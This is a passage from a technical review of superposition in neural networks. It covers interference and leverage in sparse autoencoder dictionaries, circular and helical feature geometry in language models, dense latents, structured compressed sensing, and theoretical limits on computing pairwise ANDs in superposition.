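Shortening a probe reduces interference, but it reduces the signal in the same proportion. For the three colours in the plane, probes of length 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20 along the feature directions give interference of at most 1/20, while the limit for readings at full strength is 1/2. Restoring each reading to full strength brings the largest interference back to exactly 1/2.

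### Leverage

The floor applies to all dictionaries of a given size, and a particular dictionary may be unable to reach it. To find the best that a dictionary W allows, let S = WWᵀ, and assume that the directions span the whole space. The sum of the squared responses of a probe v to all m features is vᵀSv. The leverage of feature i is

ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀS⁻¹wᵢ.

By another form of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ⟨v, wᵢ⟩² ≤ (vᵀSv)ℓᵢ. The left-hand side is 1 for a correctly scaled probe, so vᵀSv is at least 1/ℓᵢ. One unit of this is the response to feature i itself, so the squared interference on feature i sums to at least

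1/ℓᵢ − 1.

The probe S⁻¹wᵢ/ℓᵢ achieves this minimum. A feature has low leverage when its direction lies where many others do, because any probe that responds to it then responds to them too.

The leverages always sum to d, so their average is d/m. Dividing the smallest possible average interference by the floor gives the ratio

R = d(1/ℓ₁ + … + 1/ℓₘ − m)/(m(m − d)).

For a fixed sum of leverages, the sum of their reciprocals is smallest when they are all equal. R is therefore 1 if every feature has leverage d/m, and greater than 1 otherwise. The excess comes entirely from unevenness, because

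1/ℓ₁ + … + 1/ℓₘ − m²/d = Σ (ℓᵢ − c)²/(c²ℓᵢ), with c = d/m.

The three colours each have leverage 2/3, so R = 1. If we move green to (0, 1) and blue to (0.71, 0.71), halfway between red and green, the leverages become 3/4 for red and green and 1/2 for blue. Blue is now close to both other directions and is the hardest to read, and R rises to 1.11.

### Being near the floor proves little

Random directions are spread evenly, so in high dimensions their leverages are all close to d/m and R is close to 1. A trained dictionary with R near 1 may therefore be no better arranged than a random one.

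Borobia and colleagues also give an example that reaches the floor exactly but is useless, in which the feature directions are several copies of the d neuron axes. Every feature has the same leverage, so R = 1. But some features have identical directions, and no decoder can tell which of them is active. Interference is zero for most pairs of features and total for a few, and the average does not show this.

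The ratio is also insensitive to how similar the directions are overall. In the construction by Garg and colleagues, any two feature directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but the ratio is still close to 1 because the part that all the directions share adds almost equally to every leverage.

### Forty matrices from trained models

Borobia and colleagues calculated R for 40 published matrices. Twenty-four were the decoders of sparse autoencoders trained on several families of language model. The other 16 came from MLP blocks in the language model LFM2.5-350M, and each of their columns is the direction that one neuron adds to the model's activations. The matrices had 576 to 4,096 dimensions and 4.5 to 85.3 directions per dimension. The researchers rescaled every direction to length 1 and compared the results with those for random matrices of the same shapes.

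| Directions | Ratio R to the floor | Standard deviation of leverage, divided by its mean |
|---|---|---|
| 7 random matrices | 1.0000 to 1.0005 | 0.005 to 0.020 |
| 40 published matrices | 1.0055 to 1.2018 | 0.090 to 0.469 |
| Autoencoders for a randomly initialised model | 1.0038 to 1.0065 | 0.060 to 0.078 |

The last row is a control for the possibility that fitting an autoencoder might produce uneven leverage whatever the data. The research group EleutherAI had trained autoencoders by the same method on ten layers of SmolLM2-135M and on the same layers of a copy with random weights. In all ten comparisons the trained model's autoencoder was further from the floor, and the lowest ratio for the trained model, 1.0105, was above the highest for the random copy. Most of the excess therefore seems to reflect what the model had learned. The random copy's ratios are still slightly above those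 of purely random directions, so the fitting method probably contributes a little. This control covers only one small model.

The ratio depended more on the layer than on the size of the dictionary. For Qwen3-8B, it was 1.2018 at layer 17 and 1.0178 at the last layer sampled. For one layer of Pythia-160m, increasing the dictionary from 5.3 to 85.3 features per neuron only changed the ratio from 1.067 to 1.073, although the leverages became much more uneven by the measure in the table. The ratio changed little because the reciprocals in R give most weight to the features with the lowest leverage, and most of the added unevenness was among the other features.

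These are small differences in average interference. Even the highest ratio means only 20 per cent more squared interference than the floor, or about 10 per cent more in typical size. The consequences are larger for the features with the lowest leverage. If a feature's leverage is at most 1/2, some combination of the other directions equals its own direction, with coefficients whose squares sum to ℓᵢ/(1 − ℓᵢ). When these coefficients are small, an average of allowed inputs with the feature active can have exactly the same activations as an average of allowed inputs without it. A linear reading of an average is the average of the readings, so no probe and threshold can classify all of those inputs correctly. For on–off features, this must happen once the number of active features reaches

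1 + √((m − 1)ℓᵢ/(1 − ℓᵢ)).

With 2,048 neurons, 16 features per neuron and equal leverages, failure is guaranteed at 48 active features. In the 40 published matrices, failure was guaranteed for the feature with the lowest leverage at 13 to 45 active features, 4 to 40 fewer than in random matrices of the same shapes.

This failure threshold is a worst case for one feature, and it is calculated from the same leverages as R, so it isn't independent confirmation. Borobia and colleagues did not test whether autoencoders with a higher ratio are worse at reconstruction or at changing a model's behaviour. They also note that a decoder can contain directions for features that never become active. These directions change every other feature's leverage but not what the autoencoder computes. Detecting them would require activations, which the study did not use.

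### Training with two different losses

To see what training does under controlled settings, Borobia and colleagues also trained 400 small networks on an artificial task with sparse inputs. Some networks minimised the squared error and others the fourth power of the error. For each network, they used linear programming to find the exact failure point, which is the number of active features at which a probe with a threshold can no longer detect every feature on every input. A failure point of 4.5 means detection is always possible with four active features but not with five. The table shows the results for networks with two features per neuron.

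| Neurons d | R, fourth power | R, untrained | R, squared error | Failure point, fourth power | Failure point, untrained | Failure point, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0006 | 1.0187 | 18.6 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.0003 | 1.0099 | 25.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 1.0002 | 1.0049 | 29.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 1.0001 | 1.0025 | 32.3 | 10.5 | 8.9 | 1.1 |

The networks trained on squared error gave some features much shorter directions than others, and those features could not be detected reliably even when only two features were active. The difference probably arises because squared error penalises the neglect of a few features relatively lightly, whereas the fourth power penalises large errors on them heavily. The ratios of 18 to 32 are not comparable with those of the published matrices, because rescaling every direction to length 1 removes such differences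 in length.

Training on the fourth power produced better directions than chance. The improvement is hard to see in R, because the untrained networks were already within 2 per cent of the floor, but it is clear in the failure points. It may not persist in larger networks, since the trained failure point was 42 per cent higher than the untrained one at 50 neurons but only 18 per cent higher at 400. However, all the networks trained for 50,000 steps, and the largest may have needed more.

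Another experiment kept random directions fixed and trained only the readout. With 100 neurons, the trained readout had nearly twice the smallest possible squared interference for those directions, but less than a quarter of the task loss of the minimum-interference readout. Minimising average interference therefore did not minimise the task loss. When the directions were trained too, both interference and loss were low.

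### Overlaps between token vectors

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) reached a seemingly more favourable conclusion about trained networks in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They used the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, but made some features more common than others. They also modified the optimiser to push every direction towards length 1, so that the networks represented all the features instead of dropping the rare ones.

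In networks with 1,000 features and d neurons, where d ranged from 10 to 100, the vectors for the most common features became longer than 1. There were about d²/2 of these vectors, close to the maximum size of an equiangular tight frame, until they included all 1,000 features. Their average squared overlap matched the square of the Welch bound.

That match alone is weak evidence of a good arrangement, because random directions also come close to the bound. For 1,000 directions in 50 dimensions, the squared bound is 0.019, and the average squared overlap between random directions is 0.020. The variation in the sizes of the overlaps is more informative, because in an equiangular tight frame they are all the same size. In most of the networks, the sizes varied much less than they do among random directions, especially when all the features were about equally common. Rare features were less well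 arranged, and some had nearly the same direction as other features. As Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out, only the directions of the more common features resemble a frame.

Liu, Liu and Gore then examined language models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that converts the final activations into predictions. The average squared cosine similarity between token vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/d as the model width d increased, but the data were too noisy for them to fit a line.

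Liu, Liu and Gore used this pattern to explain why larger language models make better predictions. An approximation to the training loss suggests that if interference between token vectors limits a model, its excess loss should also be proportional to 1/d. Across the four families, the loss above a fitted constant fell as d to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. However, wider models usually also have more layers, and they acknowledge that their theory does not cover the part of the loss that depends on depth.

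Their measurements are consistent with those of Borobia and colleagues. Random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so a 1/d pattern does not show that training improved on chance. Matrices with 1.2 times that overlap at every width would follow the same pattern, and noisy data would hide the difference. The two measures also assume different probes. The average squared overlap is the interference when each feature direction is its own probe, while R uses the best probe for each feature. In the construction with nearly parallel directions, the average squared overlap is about 0.8, although R is close to 1.

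The 1/d pattern cannot hold for every model either. In the language models where Guha found average similarities of 0.1 or more between input token vectors, the average squared similarity is at least 0.01. That is about 20 times 1/d in a model with 2,048 dimensions. In the models whose similarities cluster around zero, large positive similarities are still more common than large negative ones. Many of the large positive similarities are between variants of one word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats".

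### Features that occur together

A 1/d pattern or an equal spread of leverage is a sensible target if features are independent. Interference is then unrelated to the value being read, so the best arrangement keeps it small. But correlated features can help reconstruct one another, as in the earlier example of "December" and "Christmas".

Suppose two features always have the same value x. A single neuron can represent both by giving each the direction 1/√2, so its activation is √2·x. Multiplying the activation by 1/√2 gives x, the correct value for each feature. Half of this value comes from the feature itself and half from interference from the other. The theorems for independent features exclude this case, and by their measure the overlap between the two features is as bad as possible.

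Prieto and colleagues studied less extreme correlations in the word autoencoders described earlier. Each input x was a list of ones and zeros recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text, and the reconstruction was ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Without the ReLU, the best solution is principal component analysis, which keeps the d directions in which the data vary most. WᵀW is then a projection, and the squared lengths of all the feature directions add up to d. Suppressing interference with a ReLU instead requires directions with a length of about 1, so their squared lengths add up to about m. Because d is smaller than m, weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, favours the principal component solution, which uses the correlations.

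In a synthetic example with 12 features arranged in a cycle, like the months, networks used both solutions. With fewer than six neurons, a network with a ReLU placed the features in a circle, as principal component analysis does. With six to ten neurons, it used pairs of opposite directions and relied on the ReLU to remove negative interference. With 12 neurons, every feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

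The networks trained on text also arranged the months in a circle. No two months had perpendicular directions, yet a linear readout recovered 98 per cent of the variance in their values. With 200 neurons, words with related meanings formed clusters. These clusters weakened at 800 neurons but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay.

Interference from correlated words improved reconstruction most when a word was too rare to get much space of its own. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed almost none of it. In real passages, related words such as the band members' surnames raised the network's output for "Beatles", and the network explained more than half of that word's variance. Interference improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the test passages that contained the word. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias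 and ReLU usually prevented a false positive.

The nonlinear account of superposition is still needed. In one network with 800 neurons, a linear readout captured at least half of the variance for only the 522 most common words, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder to reach that level. Prieto and colleagues also warn that a word can appear in the right cluster even when the network reconstructs it poorly, because the network can learn a word's topic without learning to distinguish the word from others on that topic.

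Elhage and colleagues had already found that the arrangement of correlated features depends on the available space. In their toy models, these features had perpendicular directions when there was room, nearby directions when there was less, and a single merged direction when there was less still. Features that rarely occurred together tended to have opposite directions.

Prieto and colleagues argue that correlations could explain the circles of months and clusters of related features that other researchers have reported in pretrained language models, but they did not measure any such model themselves. Their closest test used a two-layer transformer, which they trained to list the words that had appeared so far in a text rather than to predict the next one. It produced similar clusters and a circle of months.

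The features of larger models show some evidence of the same clustering. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) examined sparse autoencoder features that respond to informal language across several languages. At layer 20, the decoder directions of these features had an average cosine similarity of 0.152 with one another and an average absolute similarity of 0.0195 with randomly chosen features. In an earlier layer, their similarity with one another was about four times the random value.

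Such clusters would also produce uneven leverage, because a feature surrounded by similar directions has low leverage. The excess that Borobia and colleagues found in trained models may therefore partly reflect correlated features. In that case R would overstate the harm, because it counts even interference that helps on real inputs as harmful. Borobia and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of a linear readout depends on how often features are active together as well as on C, but they measured the published matrices without using activations, so their measurements cannot separate helpful interference from harmful.

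## Features that are not single sparse directions

A cluster of similar directions in a dictionary may be separate features that occur together, or one quantity that the network represents in several dimensions and the autoencoder has split. The recovery theorems assume that activations are sums of a few one-dimensional features, each usually inactive and each with a fixed direction. Language models depart from these assumptions in several ways, some of them milder than they first appear.

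### Circles of days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature needs several dimensions. A feature's values form a cloud of points, and the feature is reducible if some rotation splits the coordinates into statistically independent parts, as with latitude and longitude. It is also reducible if some fraction of the points lies in a lower-dimensional space, as when each breed of dog has its own axis. A feature whose points are spread all the way around a circle is irreducible.

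To search for such features, they grouped autoencoder directions by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations using one group at a time, and scored each resulting set of points for irreducibility. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. In all three, the points lay around a circle in calendar order.

They then gave larger models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They moved the activation for the named day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector, so the plane holds most of what these models use for the task. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only eight prompts correctly, so a circle in the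 activations doesn't show that a model can use it to calculate.

### Approximating a circle with n directions

Suppose that a feature's value is a point on a circle of radius 1, with all angles equally likely. The dictionary has n evenly spaced directions in the plane, and only one can be active at a time. A point at angle θ from the nearest direction gets the value cos θ, which leaves an error of length sin θ. Since θ is spread evenly between −π/n and π/n, the average squared error is

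½(1 − sin(2π/n)/(2π/n)) ≈ π²/(3n²).

| Directions n | Share of variance missed | Overlap of neighbouring directions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 0 |
| 7 | 6.4% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 3.2% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.8% | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.03% | 0.998 |

Reducing the error a hundredfold takes ten times as many directions. On the surface of a sphere, where the error is roughly 2/n, it takes a hundred times as many.

If two directions can be active at once, the three colour directions are enough to reproduce every point exactly. A penalty on the sum of the values still favours a larger dictionary, because adding directions lowers that sum for points between them. With n evenly spaced directions, the values for a point midway between two neighbours add up to 1/cos(π/n), which is 2 for three directions and 1.05 for ten. When Engels and colleagues trained an autoencoder with ten units on a circle, its directions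 spread out around the circle and only some were active on each input. An autoencoder with two units used both on every input and shifted the origin so that the values could stay non-negative.

Rotating all n directions by the same angle leaves the average error unchanged, so no particular set is the true one, and separate training runs may find different sets. Once n reaches 8, neighbouring directions overlap too much for the restricted isometry guarantee to apply.

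### Seven days or a continuous circle?

If only seven points on the circle occur, seven directions can reproduce them exactly with one active at a time. The one-dimensional sparse model then still holds, but the directions overlap unusually strongly. Engels and colleagues found that the days of the week clustered at seven points, but adding "very early" or "very late" moved a day towards its neighbours, which suggested a continuous representation of time.

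Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that suggestion, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved the weekday activation around the circle at layer 2 and measured the effect at layer 28. The effect changed little near each weekday and rapidly between weekdays. Moving the activation at layer 28 gave the smooth response others had reported, but an intervention so close to the output leaves the network few layers to process the change.

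The arcs between the days did not seem to represent the time of day either. Clock times turned the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance outside the plane, along the direction that separates late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

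Uncertainty between two days moved the activation along one day's radius towards the centre of the circle, rather than around the circle. A one-dimensional feature with variable strength would behave this way. The result may not carry over to colour or temperature, whose values are continuous. Gupta and colleagues note that the pattern arises partly because there are seven weekday tokens.

### Numbers on a helix

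Some language models represent numbers using several directions rather than one. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models represent the whole numbers from 0 to 99 on a generalised helix. One coordinate increases steadily with the number, and each of four pairs of coordinates traces a circle, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

They tested the fit in GPT-J on additions. In a prompt containing the wrong first number, they replaced that number's activation with the helix point for the right one and measured how much the model's score for the right answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the full activation and 6.1 for its first nine principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not have this effect, and numbers left out of the fit still followed the curve. But the helix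 did worse than principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it does not capture everything about how these models represent numbers.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B to see what they learn for such curves. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders learned some units that respond to the last digit, and so activate every ten years, and others that respond to the decade. Each unit covered a limited range and overlapped with others.

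A compact solution would use a fixed group of units, about as many as the curve has dimensions. The autoencoders needed many more units before the reconstruction stopped improving. In synthetic data with 48 known shapes, the group was most compact when about four units were active. Having fewer active units broke the shapes into unrelated pieces, while having more active units spread each shape over redundant ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a curve well even though the curve can't be identified from any single unit.

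### Hierarchies

In the earlier example, "dog" is active only when "pet" is. Suppose their directions are perpendicular and both features have value 1. With one direction for each feature, representing a dog takes two active units with values that sum to 2. If the dictionary instead has a direction halfway between the two, it takes one unit with a value of 1.41. Sparsity limits and penalties both favour the merged direction, so the "pet" unit stays inactive on dogs, and anyone using it to find pets would miss the dogs. This is called absorption, and Shi and colleagues include it among the documented failures of autoencoders. *Tree SAE* (2026) and the matching-pursuit autoencoders described earlier are designed to learn hierarchies directly.

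### Units that are active much of the time

Autoencoders also produce units that are not sparse. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) found one unit in GPT-2 that was active on about 40 per cent of tokens, more often later in the text, and another that was active on about 35 per cent, mostly early on. Some of the densest units formed pairs with nearly opposite directions. Gao and colleagues suspected a training failure in which one unit cancels the other's spurious activity.

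In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoder training creates the dense units, defined as those active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. They removed the subspace spanned by these units from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. It learned almost no dense units. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse units did not have this effect, so the dense signal is present in the activations.

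The opposite pairs arise because an autoencoder with non-negative activations needs two opposite directions to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is always present, one of the two directions is active on nearly every input. Some of the pairs track position in a sentence or paragraph, and one is closely related to how uncertain the model is about the next token.

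A few such dimensions barely affect the theory. If r of them are known, projecting them out leaves an ordinary sparse problem in d − r dimensions. With r = 100 in a layer of 2,304 neurons, this removes about 4 per cent of the width.

Another group of dense units is more troubling because their meaning seems to change from text to text. In one passage, one unit of a pair marked facts about a casino and the other marked the search for a buyer, while in another passage they marked healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed activations towards one unit or the other and asked a language model which unit's examples the resulting text resembled. For the pairs with the clearest effects, the model answered "unclear" 2 to 5 per cent of the time when the examples came from the same passage, and 53 to 80 per cent of the time when they came from other passages. The units might still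 represent an abstract property that is hard to put into words, but if they don't, no fixed list of features and directions describes them.

### What autoencoders leave out

The trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B discussed earlier left 15 per cent of the variance unexplained. Researchers often call this remainder "dark matter", and it has several possible causes.

Curved features alone probably do not explain the missing 15 per cent of the variance. If every feature were a circle and the dictionary represented it with one direction at a time, a loss that large would mean that the dictionary had only four or five directions per circle. Rare features missing from the dictionary could account for the loss if feature frequencies fall slowly enough. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i and all features are equally strong when active, a perfect dictionary of the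 73,728 most common would miss 15 per cent of the variance when there are about 600,000 in total. With frequencies proportional to 1/i², it would miss almost nothing. The one-step encoder also causes some of the loss. On CLIP, matching pursuit recovered about a fifth of the variance that the standard encoder missed.

The remaining possibility is that part of the activation vector isn't sparse in any dictionary. The unexplained variance could understate the size of that part, because a large dictionary also fits noise. A hundred directions chosen greedily from 73,728 random ones in 2,304 dimensions would explain roughly half the variance of pure noise.

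### Recovery when sparsity has structure

Compressed sensing has an answer to many of these departures. In the proof that random dictionaries satisfy restricted isometry, the union bound covers every set of k features. If only S sets can occur, it need only cover those. Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues (2008), in *Model-Based Compressive Sensing*, use the resulting theorem, due to Blumensath and Davies. A random dictionary preserves the squared lengths of all vectors with allowed supports to within a factor of 1 ± δ, with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ, if

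d ≥ (2/(cδ²)) (ln(2S) + k ln(12/δ) + t),

where c is a constant. For ordinary sparsity, ln S is about k ln(em/k), which gives the usual rate.

If the active features must form a connected part of a binary tree that includes its root, S is at most (2e)ᵏ/(k + 1), so the required dimension is proportional to k, however many features there are. For 100 active features out of a million, ln S falls from about 1,020 to 165. The other large term does not change, so at δ = 0.1 the required dimension falls by a little over half. The reduction may be smaller for a hierarchy of concepts, because a feature can have many children. If each feature can have up to 1,000 children, ln S can still be about 790.

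Circles and helices correspond to blocks, groups of r coordinates that are active together. If g blocks out of G are active, the required dimension is of order

gr + g ln(G/g), instead of gr ln(G/g),

because the decoder has to locate each block only once. Taking the constants as 1, 50 active circles out of 500,000 need about 560 neurons instead of 920. Ten active nine-dimensional features out of 100,000 need about 180 instead of 830. There is also plenty of room for the blocks. Engels and colleagues prove that the number of nearly perpendicular r-dimensional subspaces can grow exponentially with d, although the exponent in their guarantee shrinks as 1/r². Random subspaces avoid most of that loss, since the largest overlap between two of them is typically only of order √(r/d).

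The decoders need little change. Iterative hard thresholding keeps the k largest values at each step, while the structured version keeps the best allowed set, such as the g blocks with the largest norm. In simulations with tree-structured signals of length 1,024, Baraniuk and colleagues achieved nearly perfect recovery with 3k measurements, while the unstructured version of their algorithm needed 5k. Small departures from the assumed structure add only a small error, but arbitrary signals again require on the order of k ln(m/k) measurements.

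### Finding the structure in activations

The theorems assume that the blocks or trees are known, but in a trained network they are not. Bhalla and colleagues train an ordinary autoencoder and then look for blocks based on which units are active together. They fit an Ising model, which gives each pair of units a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two units are active together more often than the rest of the model explains, and negative if less often. Units that jointly span a curve tend to have positive couplings, while units that cover separate stretches of it tend to have negative ones, so a strong coupling of either sign suggests that two units belong to the same block.

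In a small test with three units each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings separated the three groups, but the cosine similarity of the directions did not. Applied to a whole autoencoder, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one that nobody had looked for, about imprecision and measurement error in scientific writing. Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround because units that respond to several things blur the couplings.

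In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) starts from a named concept and activations labelled with its values. The method assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the input. Averaging the activations for one value then gives that value's point on the concept's curve plus a constant, because the other features contribute the same average for every value. The method's weakness is the independence assumption. If snow is mentioned more often at low temperatures, for example, the estimated curve for temperature includes part of the "snow" direction.

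### Richer pieces or a different model?

The circles, helices and opposite pairs fit a model in which activations are still sparse sums, but some components have several dimensions or are always active. The units that change meaning between texts fit this model poorly, and the unexplained variance may or may not fit it. A better fit would not show that the model is correct, because components with more dimensions will fit almost any data better.

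A fairer comparison would give both kinds of dictionary the same number of active values and test them on new inputs. If blocks are the right units, they should explain more than single directions do, and their advantage should shrink in a copy of the network with random weights. For a concept on a curve, the error should fall as 1/n² as the dictionary adds directions, and disappear once the dictionary contains the right plane. Moving along the curve in an early layer should also produce intermediate behaviour. This did not happen with weekdays, but it might with colours or temperatures.

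Changing one feature while keeping the rest of the text fixed tests whether the features' contributions add. Gupta and colleagues swapped the weekday at the end of thousands of web excerpts. In the weekday plane, activations for the same day were widely scattered across excerpts, but subtracting each excerpt's average over the seven days removed about 87 per cent of the squared scatter. The text before the weekday therefore mostly shifts all seven days together, as an additive model predicts. If similar swaps for other concepts produced changes that depended strongly on the surrounding text, the contributions would not simply add, so larger blocks would not help.

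## Computing with superposed features

Suppose a layer stores "the text is in French" and "the text is about cooking" as two of its many superposed features. A later layer may need a third feature that is active only when both are. Compressed sensing has no counterpart to this step, because its decoder only recovers the stored signal. A network has to compute new features from the stored ones, write them in superposition to another layer, and repeat this many times. Each step adds interference, and the weights also have to specify which features to combine.

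The simplest new feature is the AND of two on–off features. Computing it requires a nonlinearity, because a weighted sum that is 0 when either feature is active alone is also 0 when both are active. One neuron is enough, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise. But a million features form about 500 billion pairs, so using one neuron per pair is impractical.

### All pairs from shared neurons

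Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show that a layer can compute every pairwise AND with far fewer neurons than pairs. In the basic version, the inputs are not yet in superposition, so each feature arrives on its own line:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1 and a bias of −1. The neuron then fires only if at least two of its features are active.
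2. To read the AND of features i and j, average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

If both features are active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only feature i is active, a neuron fires only if it is connected to another active feature. If neither is active, it fires only if it is connected to at least two other active features. These false activations are rare when few features are active.

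Let q be the probability that a neuron is connected to a given feature. When one feature of the pair is active, the average false reading is (k − 1)q, so q should be small. But a pair shares only about q²d neurons, so if q is too small, the reading averages over too few neurons to be reliable. Hänni and colleagues set q to log²(m)/√d. They prove that, for fixed k, a number of neurons proportional to 1/ε² times a power of log m is enough to keep every reading within ε of the correct value on every k-sparse input.

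That power is eight, and Shi and colleagues point out that log₂⁸(m) is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. Typical inputs need far fewer neurons. With ten active features, q = 0.025 and a threshold of 1/2, the exponential bound used for random directions gives about 275,000 neurons for a 99 per cent chance of computing all 500 billion ANDs correctly on a given input. Each neuron then connects to about 25,000 features, and each pair of features shares about 170 neurons.

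Superposed inputs require a larger d, because each neuron must read its features from the activation vector, which introduces interference. A neuron connected to qm features adds up qm readings, each with an error of about √(k/d). If the errors have random signs, their total is about √(qmk/d). With q near 1/√d, this stays small only if d is at least of order (km)^(2/3). The paper's abstract gives the same power of m, but its theorem gives √m/ε², both ignoring logarithmic factors.

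Hänni and colleagues prove that every pairwise AND can be read from a layer with random, normally distributed weights and no biases, so the connections do not have to be designed for the task. The probe for features i and j gives a neuron the weight +1 if its weights from the two features have the same sign and −1 if they differ. When either feature is inactive, the contributions cancel on average. When both are active, neurons with matching signs receive more widely spread inputs than the others, which makes their average output after the ReLU higher. The remaining error is of order 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

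A linear probe can therefore detect a combination of features that the network has never learned to use. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this explains Sam Marks's observation that probes can read arbitrary exclusive-ors ("one or the other but not both") from language models.

### Cleaning up between layers

Small errors grow when one such layer feeds into the next. The readings for active and inactive cases therefore need a margin between them, and the network must restore that margin after every step. A threshold that separates the cases without a margin is not enough, because some inputs may lie arbitrarily close to it. Hänni and colleagues give an example of two separable features whose AND no single layer can make separable.

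Their solution is a layer that rewrites the features without changing them:

1. Give each feature a new random code of about √(d/k) neurons, with a weight of +1 or −1 on each.
2. Let each neuron add up the readings of the features assigned to it, with these signs.
3. Round the sum to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase built from ReLUs.

The steps of the staircase are flat within 1/3 of each whole number, so they remove any total error below 1/3. The remaining error is new interference from shared neurons. A feature's code overlaps with those of the active features in about one neuron out of √(d/k), so this error is about √(k/d), regardless of how many layers came before.

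The limit on m comes from the second step. Each neuron adds up about m/√(dk) readings, and their combined error must stay below 1/3. For a fixed k, this allows m to grow like d^(3/2). A network that alternates AND layers with clean-up layers can then simulate any logical circuit with m values per step, as long as at most k of them are ever active. The network's width is of order m^(2/3)k², ignoring logarithms, and each step of the circuit takes two layers. The result holds for all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the paper supports it only with a proof sketch and draft material.

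These growth rates are of little use for networks of ordinary size. If ten features are active and every neuron has to round correctly, the clean-up layer would, by a rough estimate, need more than several hundred thousand neurons to hold more features than neurons.

### Counting what the weights must specify

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found a limit that no clever design can avoid. A network whose parameters take up B bits can compute at most 2ᴮ different functions, one for each setting of the bits. Suppose that the same architecture must be able to compute any list of m′ ANDs, in any order, depending on its parameters. Even for one fixed set of pairs there are m′! orders, and each is a different function, so

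B ≥ log₂(m′!) ≈ m′ log₂(m′/e).

The order matters because the next layer's weights depend on which output is which. The same count applies even if the network computes no logic and only has to move m′ stored features to new positions.

For a million ANDs, the bound is about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 million 8-bit weights. A square matrix with that many weights has about 1,520 rows. In general, a network with a constant number of d-by-d matrices and a constant number of bits per weight has order d² bits, so d must be at least of order √(m′ log m′).

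The bound grows at the same rate even if the network is allowed some mistakes. Adler and Shavit choose m′ test inputs, each of which makes a different AND true, and let the network fail on a fraction ε of them, for any ε below one half. They keep only orders that disagree with one another on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs. Someone with only the network's parameters could run it on all the test inputs and find the one order that fits best. The parameters must therefore still contain enough bits to identify that order, and enough orders remain to give the same growth rate.

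Storing m features takes far fewer neurons than computing them, only order log m when the number of active features is fixed. An architecture with d neurons can store exponentially many features but compute only order d²/log d of them. For d = 12,288, a single square matrix of 8-bit weights has enough bits to specify about 50 million ANDs in arbitrary order, while a space of the same width can hold at least 10²⁶ directions with overlaps of at most 0.1.

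The all-pairs construction is consistent with this limit, even though it produces about m²/2 ANDs with very few neurons, because it always computes the same function and its weights don't have to record any choice. As Shi and colleagues explain, the lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to carry out every task in a family, and a particular function can need much less. The probe determines which AND is read, and a network that used the probes would have to store them in its later weights. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies the all-pairs task in a small model, stays far from the limit because it restricts the number of neurons but allows many parameters.

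Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches their bound, using order √m′ log m′ neurons and a constant number of layers. For features that appear in few ANDs, it assigns each AND its own random set of neurons, sends both inputs there and subtracts 1, so that those neurons are active only if both inputs are. Features that appear in many ANDs need separate treatment. The construction makes no errors, so any number of such steps can be chained, but it assumes at most two active features. Allowing k active features multiplies the width by order k2ᵏ log m, which for k = 10 is about 10,000 times log m. In later work, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit found the same routing pattern in small networks trained on sparse AND formulas.

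### Thresholds for reading every AND

Both constructions leave out constants. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, calculate them for the simpler problem of how wide a stored vector must be for one layer of threshold units to read every pairwise AND from it. They count only the width d and give each AND its own unit, so their result is about access to the features, not the total size of a network.

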